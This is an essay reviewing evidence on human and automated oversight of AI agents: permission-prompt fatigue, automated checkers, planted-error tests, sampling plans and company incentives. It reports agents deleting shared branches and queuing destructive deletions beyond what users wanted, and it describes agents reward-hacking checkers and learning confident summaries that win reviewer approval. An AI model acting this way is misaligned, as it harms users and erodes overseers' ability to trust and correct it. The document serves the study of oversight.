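| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the checker, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a tester would have achieved almost nothing, because the testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the checker missed.

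Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but it could also be sensible learning, since 50 harmless prompts are some evidence that the next will be harmless too. Unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, people who click quickly may also be overrepresented among those who saw it late.

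Fatigue is a weaker explanation for how poorly the testers checked at the start. They let through about 83% of the early dangerous commands, and repetition raised this to about 95%. Most of them missed the danger even when the prompts were still fairly new, whereas the argument from convenience describes people who check well at first and then relax.

The test conditions may partly explain the result. A destructive command could not harm any project the testers cared about, so approving it without much thought was close to sensible. Some testers may not have understood the command, as Lee often didn't. Developers working on their own code might do better, because they have more to lose and know which files matter. But they don't feel that someone is evaluating them, a feeling that may have made the testers more careful than usual.

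Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the comparison to support its decision to make auto mode the default. It also chose clearly dangerous commands, which may have been easier for the checker to catch than those in real use. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the checker would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

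In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4%, so it apparently does not achieve its high catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session, counting it as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for.

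Those percentages do not apply to ordinary sessions, which are presumably much safer than flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. If so, manual approval would look more dangerous than it is.

### An agent that deleted shared work

Anthropic's engineers describe a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour in which an agent destroyed data. A user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same software, and programmers often keep one copy on their own computer and another on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

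The engineers do not say whether anyone approved the command or how much work the team lost, so this is not clear evidence that a user had stopped checking. A permission prompt might not have helped, because the user had just asked the agent to remove branches and would have seen a command that did so. To catch the error, the user would have had to notice that the command applied to the shared server, and perhaps work out which branches matched the pattern.

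The automated checker has trouble with the same kind of case. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The engineers say that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, though the evidence from the paid testers suggests that few people do.

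An agent can also do far more damage than it would by deleting a few branches. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. The checker flagged the commands before they ran.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

Reading a command, which is usually short, is often enough to see that it is dangerous. Errors in the longer code an agent writes are often harder to see. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another resumed checking only after an AI cited a nonexistent article, which the interviewee said "snapped me out of it".

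The researchers then tested 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an obvious defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

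They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (28%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51%). They did something beyond the required check in over 90% of tasks in both rounds, so the improvement came from choosing better checks rather than checking more often. In one task, for example, the function had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

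The improvement may not carry over to ordinary work. One participant was surprised to have failed a task in the first round, suspected a trap, and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Users outside a study seldom learn so soon that they have missed something, and they have no reason to suspect that anyone planted it.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

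| Stage | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by other routes. The largest share of unfixed defects came from people who made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. They may have been saving effort, or this may have been the best check they could think of. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

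Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). The extra effort may have helped them catch it, but they must have spent part of the extra time fixing it.

To delegate sensibly, people need some idea of when the agent is likely to be wrong, and these participants had very little. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. Someone that sure of the code has no apparent reason to keep checking, even if they are willing to make the effort.

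Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after the obvious defect, but in only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success can relax them again. This would be a very fast version of the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

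But the 9% comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious one, so if the effect of a visible failure had worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance could easily have exaggerated it.

The study is also a poor test of how people check reliable agents. Its agent got two-thirds of the functions wrong, so neither rare errors nor long familiarity can explain why people missed so much. The tasks were short exercises, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

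### Right answers from the wrong method

A good enough test would have exposed each of those silent defects. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes errors, including one that did not show in the result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents could do its routine work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group, but the agent used data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only when the team reviewed the agent's steps, and described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically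 wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a less typical fly.

Another task was to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. One of the programming languages involved counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher had a quick check for larger mistakes, plotting the left and right legs to see whether they alternated, but it would miss this one because the legs would still alternate if the labels were one frame out.

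The scientists reviewed the agents' steps because they were evaluating the agents. Someone using an agent to save time would have less reason to recheck an analysis that had produced a believable answer. The record of an agent's steps can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from east to west.

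Passi and Singh argue that a pause button or approval prompt is of little use to people who can't tell what the agent has done. Part of the obstacle is effort, since a determined person could read all 7,230 words. But reading them would not be enough for someone who didn't know that each fly needs its own average.

### How often developers say they review AI code

Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which provides the most direct survey evidence on how often developers review AI-written code. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history). Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap.

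The gap does not necessarily show neglect, since a developer who checks everything except trivial changes would be among the 52% who don't "always" check. The 48% who do may still miss many defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants nearly always did some extra checking but fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

Blind faith in AI does not seem to be the main reason developers skip checks. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) summarises a separate survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, in which 83% of respondents used AI tools at work but only 6.6% trusted the output for many tasks, including important decisions. If the two surveys sampled similar people, many developers sometimes leave code unchecked despite doubting it. This is consistent with the effort position, but the developers may instead have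 judged that the particular change did not matter much.

Reviewing AI code may also be unusually hard. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said it took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), an article on the news site VentureBeat, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written, and 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

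Kerner also reports a growing review workload, a cause of reduced checking that does not depend on individual motivation or attention. Half of the respondents said that the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A team with the same hours for review and 25% more pull requests has 20% less time for each.

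## Whether checking can be kept up at a price people will pay

Most advice on keeping people alert requires them to do more, such as giving reasons for an approval or writing down their own answer first. If people skip checks because checking takes effort, they will probably skip these steps too. A programmer who turns off permission prompts would be just as quick to turn off a feature that requires reasons.

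A remedy therefore has to raise the catch rate, and people have to keep using it. Suppose users normally catch 30% of a tool's errors. A demanding remedy doubles that to 60%, but three-quarters of users switch it off, so the overall catch rate is 37.5%. A milder remedy that raises the rate to 45% does more good if nobody switches it off. Researchers have often measured how a remedy affects errors but seldom whether people keep using it. Their experiments tend to be short, and participants usually can't turn the remedy off.

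### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think for themselves before accepting its answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that the idea comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

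In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues ran the best-known test with AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion (and could then revise their answer), click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

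| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's wrong suggestions, but it barely changed their overall score. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72% without forcing). People may simply have become warier of the AI, which is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

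Ghosh and colleagues say that people often found the most effective designs in this experiment frustrating or cumbersome. The average ratings suggest a milder dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) but were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. More worryingly, the people who most wanted to keep using a system tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chose its designs by customer satisfaction might therefore choose ones that let more errors through.

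The participants were also paid for their time. Someone who consults an AI 60 times a day would lose half an hour to 30-second waits, and would probably look for a faster tool.

Some kinds of forcing may take less effort. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging a draft, some people answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, others answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some answered both sets. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. But users found the what-if questions more helpful, and asking both sets may have been no better than asking neither.

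Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people used an AI's recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias those recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Forcing also failed to help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

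One reason may be that thinking first only helps people whose own answer has a fair chance of being right. In the meals experiment, people without AI picked the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong. A user who can't tell what a command does would gain little from guessing before seeing the AI's explanation.

### Planting errors

Airport baggage screeners also look for rare targets. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the threat was fictitious. Screeners therefore see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed an inserted one, and the airport can estimate each person's catch rate.

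Extra targets and feedback helped the students Becker and colleagues tested, which is some reason to expect this to work. The benefit is harder to show at an airport, because nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss. A screener whose score on the projected images improves may have become better at finding threats, or only at recognising the software's pictures.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents too. A reviewer who misses them could take a break, move to other work or retrain. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Such tracking, like a camera that watches a driver's eyes, takes no effort from the person checking, but it can't show whether they understood what they saw. They offer no measurements of how well these ideas work. They warn that employers could use the data to judge staff,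 and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

An employer also needs many planted errors to learn much about one person. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. A reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day, one of them containing a planted error, would take about ten months to reach 200 planted errors. An organisation with 50 reviewers could learn their average catch rate within a week.

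Planted errors must also do no harm when people miss them. Anthropic's planted commands never ran, but if the planted error is a false figure in a contract, somebody has to record it and remove it before anyone signs.

The software has probably lasted partly because airport screeners can't switch it off. Employers can impose planted errors on staff in the same way. But few people would choose to have errors planted in their own tools' output, so this remedy is unlikely to help someone using an AI agent at home.

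### Fewer and larger decisions

Another approach is to ask people to check less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating an expert's attention as scarce. The user decides in advance what the agent may do alone, and ordinary software checks whatever needs no judgement. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking about each one.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and the user spends two seconds approving each, for a total of about 33 minutes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, eight of the 1,000 would be irreversible. If the agent asked only about those eight, the user could spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes. If two of the 1,000 were dangerous and both were irreversible, they would also make up a quarter of the user's decisions instead of one in 500, so the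 rare-target effect should be much weaker.

People are likely to keep reviewing actions in groups, rather than one at a time, because it saves them work. There is less evidence that it helps them catch more errors. Claude Code's users rejected a much larger share of plans than of permission prompts, but the plans may have deserved rejection more often. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in individual prompts and in grouped reviews, then comparing how many errors people catch in each.

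Larger decisions also cause problems. A user who gets 1,000 changed lines to review at once may skim them. Reviewing a batch after the agent has finished comes too late for actions that can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, though the agent may act differently.

A person or a program also has to decide which actions the user sees. If the software wrongly classes deleting a database as reversible, the user never gets the chance to object.

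### AI help for the person checking

If checking is too much work, AI could do part of it and leave the final judgement to a person. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

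Some raters worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification, in random order. In a third version, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Kind of help | All questions, without help | All questions, with help | Where that AI was wrong, without help | Where that AI was wrong, with help |
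|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The raters without help never saw the AI's answer, so 36.7% is the share of the AI's errors that their own answers would have corrected.

Sonnet alone was right on about 653 of every 1,000 questions. Showing people its three answers added about 48 correct human answers on those questions and removed about 56 on the other 347, where Sonnet was wrong. For oversight, the result is worse than that net loss of about 8, because the 48 gains came where the AI was already right and needed no correction.

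Raters couldn't see how the AI ranked the answers, so they couldn't simply pick the one it ranked highest. But in two of the question sets, when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% and 16% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one, which is worse than picking at random. The top-ranked answer may have come with the most persuasive justification, or people and AI may tend to make the same mistakes.

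The other kind of help left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers. In 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks, so raters were again approving a machine's work.

Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole fall. They also chose questions that both people and AI often get wrong. The results varied widely. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but the three-answer version lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The AI that helped raters with those factual questions could not search the web, unlike the version whose errors the researchers counted.

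The catch rate was somewhat less discouraging in an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which showed people an AI's two most likely answers to each of 191 questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by about five on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's answers did not make people worse at correcting its errors, but there is little sign that it made them better.

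Both studies also tested choosing, for each question, between an unaided person's answer and the AI's. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3% this way. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a perfect selector would have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But even the best selection rule for each of the 260 combinations they tried did slightly worse, on average, than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. People and AI make different mistakes, but their confidence is not a good enough guide to which of them is right.

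Giving people evidence looks more promising than giving them answers. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier research found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results without the AI's verdict. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the line through the maze worked similarly, since anyone could see that it crossed a wall. Arguments for both sides may help too. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioned GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions it got wrong, but no better overall.

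Evidence is not always enough for people to catch an AI's mistakes. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Handing the check to another program

An automated checker spares people the effort of routine checking, and it checks the thousandth command as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the checker blocked 89% of them, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Users are also likely to keep the checker on if it rarely blocks anything they want.

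The main new risk is that the checker may fail on the same questions as the system it checks. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale from 0, where errors are unrelated, to 1, where two sources fail on exactly the same questions. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while human-AI pairs scored 0.41. Suppose two sources are each wrong on 35% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, the second would be wrong on 35% of the questions the first got wrong. At 0.41 that rises to about 62%, and at 0.60 to about 74%.

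A second AI model is therefore a less independent check than a person who answers the same question with equal care. But if the person approves nearly everything, the model can catch more errors, even if it shares many blind spots with the agent it checks.

Xu and colleagues list other weaknesses of an automated overseer. It may be vulnerable to deceptive inputs, confident when it is wrong, and open to *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted. If a company trains an agent on a checker's verdicts, the agent may learn to produce work that passes the checker instead of work that is safe. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same danger with tired human reviewers, whose careless approvals can become training data.

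People then have to check the checker, which would be even harder than watching the agent. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, 100 of them dangerous, and the checker blocks 89 of those. Someone reading the actions it allowed would be looking for 11 dangerous ones among nearly 100,000, or about one in 9,000. Players of the luggage game missed most of the rarest items.

Testing an automated checker with planted errors makes more sense. A program can't resent being tested, and engineers can run thousands of dangerous commands past it in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update. But the test covers only dangers the engineers thought of, so somebody still has to investigate the accidents and near misses that the checker fails to catch in real use.

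### Reducing review on a schedule

An organisation can also deliberately reduce checking in steps, tying each step to evidence. Utah is trying this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the one-year pilot, which the company Nolla Health runs for adults in the state.

For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

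The early stages provide fairly good evidence about the AI's error rate. If the true rate is 1%, a physician who spots every error has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 prescriptions, and a 99% chance in 500. Finding no errors in 100 prescriptions would therefore prove little, but finding none in 500 would be strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. This assumes one prescription per patient and daily reviews that cover them all.

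A weekly sample is much weaker. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician reads a random 20 of them. That is the 10% rate planned for an earlier Utah pilot on renewing prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*n*, where *p* is the error rate, *d* is the physician's catch rate and *n* is the number of prescriptions read. With an error rate of 1%, the chances are:

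| Prescriptions read | Time at 20 a week | If the physician spots every error | If the physician spots half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 15 weeks | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 30 weeks | 99.8% | 95% |

In the 15 weeks it takes to reach 95%, the AI would write about 3,000 prescriptions, 30 of them wrong. Whatever the error rate, if a physician reads a random tenth of the prescriptions and spots every error in them, the first error they find will on average be the tenth the AI has made. If they spot only half the errors in the prescriptions they read, it will on average be the twentieth. An organisation can therefore choose its sampling rate based on how many errors it could tolerate before finding one. Nine missed errors may be tolerable in prescriptions for acne cream but would not be in doses of chemotherapy.

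Sampling is better at detecting a sudden rise in errors. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

These calculations assume that physicians can tell an error from a difference of opinion. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagree with 4% of recommendations, a sample of 20 will contain a disagreement in most weeks, and an extra error every five weeks will be hard to notice. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians in the renewal pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Following up with patients to see whether the treatment worked would help separate errors from differences of opinion.

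The campaign group Public Citizen objects to such designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, and a sample can't protect the patients whose prescriptions nobody reads. But continuous review protects patients only if the reviewer stays alert. A physician who reads all 200 prescriptions a week and catches 10% of the errors finds only slightly more errors than one who does a tenth of the reading, checking 20 carefully and catching 80% of the errors in them.

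*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $180 an hour and a careful review takes two minutes, each review would cost $6, more than a month's subscription. Reviewing one prescription in ten would cost an average of 60 cents per prescription.

A plan also makes it harder to relax checking too soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the renewal pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors involved, after its first five months of results came out. Those results relied on reviews by the company's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Similarly, Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the acne pilot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an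 approval be responsible for giving it.

The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Cost to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% in one experiment, but failed in others | Extra time and thought on every decision | Users can switch it off, and it helps little if they can't judge the answer themselves |
| Planted errors | Extra targets with feedback helped people find rare ones in the laboratory; little direct evidence with AI | Time spent on false errors, and being watched | People may learn to spot only the planted errors |
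| Fewer, larger decisions | Users reject far more plans than permission prompts, but catch rates are unknown | Less than approving every action | Depends on correctly sorting out which actions matter |
| AI that suggests answers | Little or no overall gain, and people corrected fewer of the AI's errors in the larger study | Reading the suggestions | People adopt the AI's mistakes |
| AI that shows evidence | Worked well in mazes, where errors were easy to see | Small if the evidence is quick to check | Many errors leave no obvious sign |
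| Automated checker | Blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands | Almost none, apart from occasional wrong blocks | May share the agent's blind spots, and needs testing itself |
| Planned reduction with sampling | Calculation shows that it can detect large changes within weeks; the Utah pilots are still under way | Falls as review is reduced | Several errors usually get through before anyone finds one |

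## Fourth position: whether organisations keep oversight when individuals let it go

An airport screener cannot switch off the software that plants false threats, because the airport decides whether to use it. The fourth position generalises from cases like this, holding that organisations will keep AI systems under control when individual users stop checking, because a company stands to lose more from an AI system's mistakes than the employee who overlooked them. If so, the argument from convenience fails at its last step, because users could stop checking without leaving the systems unmonitored.

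### Lee's case for ordinary management

Lee gave Claude Code blanket permission for many commands but did not think this left the agent out of control. As Lee explains in Understanding AI, the agent could reach only the files in the folder where it was working, so it could not read Lee's email or damage the computer's system files. Some other coding agents run on a separate virtual machine in the cloud and cannot affect anything outside it. Security engineers call this the *principle of least privilege*, meaning that each worker or program gets only the access its task requires.

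Companies apply the principle loosely to employees, who do many different tasks in a week. Lee argues that they can be stricter with AI agents. A company can make a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files for that task, and delete the copy if the result is poor.

The agent's code then goes through checks that software companies developed for human programmers. A version control system records every change, so the company can undo it. Automated tests check for faults, an experienced developer reviews the change, and the company may release it to 1% of users first. Lee sees a similar pattern in factories, clinical trials and lawsuits, where somebody writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. An AI agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months, so even a month's review would make little difference to the opening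 date.

Several of these measures do not depend on anyone staying alert. An engineer only has to restrict an agent to one folder once, and the restriction still applies to the agent's thousandth action. It therefore addresses both the effort and the attention positions well. Anthropic made a similar change when it replaced most permission prompts with an automated checker, which caught far more of the planted commands than people did.

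Restricting an agent's access helps less when the task itself is risky. An agent that pays a company's invoices needs access to the company's money. Somebody also has to set narrow limits and keep them narrow, and people may avoid that work too. Many of the standing rules that Claude Code's users wrote let the agent run almost anything. Lee also expected coding agents to leave programmers more time to review code, but in the survey Kerner reported, review now appears to be a common bottleneck.

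In a comment on Lee's article, one reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI could hack its way out of a restricted environment or persuade people to approve its plans. Lee responds to similar worries by saying that organisations have long experience managing people with hidden motives. But he also says he does not really believe in superintelligence, so this disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become.

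### Why a company might want to keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept part of the argument from convenience. If a person has to approve everything an AI system does, they expect that either the person will become a "rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor will win. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight. A company can instead audit a system before and during its use, or have software alert a person when the system behaves unusually. It can also install circuit breakers, which stop the system when it crosses a set threshold.

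Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep overseeing AI mainly for commercial reasons: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards supervising machines.

Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains why some of these companies did better than others. That is plausible for Cruise, which could not operate normally without a licence, but a few companies are weak evidence for a general rule.

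They also give the counterexample of social media companies, which have arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms more. People can usually trace a car crash to a car, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

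A company's motive for keeping control therefore depends on whether anyone can trace the harm back to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies systematically discount the risk from unchecked AI work because the harm is delayed, spread out, and falls first on customers or partners. The same is often true of the harm when an employee skips a check, so it isn't safe to assume that the employer has a stronger motive to keep checking. If an AI system slightly misjudges thousands of job applicants, the harm is probably hard to trace, as it is with a social media algorithm, and not easy to trace, as it is with a self-driving car.

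### Whether competition makes companies cut checking

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) argues that companies may not be free to keep control even if they want to. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to cut expensive human verification or lose to rivals that do. People would then hand power to AI systems without the systems plotting for it.

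According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), customers, liability law and regulation all give AI companies reasons to be careful, but these seem weaker than in other industries, and competition can weaken them further. Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to keep checking their AI systems' work. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps checking | Rival cuts checking |
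|---|---|---|
| Company keeps checking | £10 million | £5 million |
| Company cuts checking | £12 million | £7 million |

The company earns £2 million more by cutting checking, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore cut, and each earns £7 million instead of the £10 million it would have earned if both had kept checking. If a company that cuts checking also pays an average of £3 million a year in damages, cutting earns it £9 million when its rival keeps checking and £4 million when its rival cuts. Keeping its checks would earn it £10 million or £5 million, so it does better to keep them in either case.

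Narayanan and Kapoor give roughly this reply. They note that companies have often raced to cut safety costs, for example in mining, meatpacking and the steamboat industry, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs. Bengio and colleagues want similar remedies. They would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm and make them show with evidence that their systems' risks are acceptable, but they think governments are far behind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if companies adopted AI faster than regulators could respond. They also leave out military AI, one of the cases that worry Bengio and colleagues.

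Lee argues instead that many organisations could already be much more productive if they cut back on oversight, but don't because a serious mistake in finance or medicine would do more harm than the extra speed would do good. The managers who approve decisions about oversight also know that they won't be fired for holding too many meetings.

This is good evidence about the past, but AI increases the share of a project's time that a company can save by dropping review. If a project takes 20 days of work and ten days of review, a rival that skips review finishes in 20 days instead of 30, or one and a half times as fast. If AI cuts the work to one day and review still takes ten, the rival finishes in one day instead of 11, or 11 times as fast. Lee's point about factories still holds, since construction takes months either way. So competition should threaten review most in work done entirely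 on computers, such as software, where AI agents are also most common.

### Reviewers who can no longer review

A company might resist this pressure and keep its human reviewers, but they could still become worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and solving problems themselves, and they need that practice to notice the agent's mistakes. New employees may never learn these skills. The evidence that such skills fade is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but organisations that rely on expert review can't ignore the possibility.

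Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approvals can make later AI systems harder to oversee. Companies often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. Suppose tired reviewers approve 70% of an agent's plans when it presents them in detail, with the risks listed, and 90% when it presents them as short, confident summaries. If the company trains the agent to win approval, the agent will learn to write summaries, even if the plans behind them contain more errors. Reviewers then see fewer signs of trouble and approve still more. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent might similarly learn which kinds of failure reviewers seldom notice.

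Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not report measuring it in a working product. The loop can only occur if the company treats approval as success. A company can weaken it by comparing approvals with an independent measure, such as an audit of whether the approved work was right.

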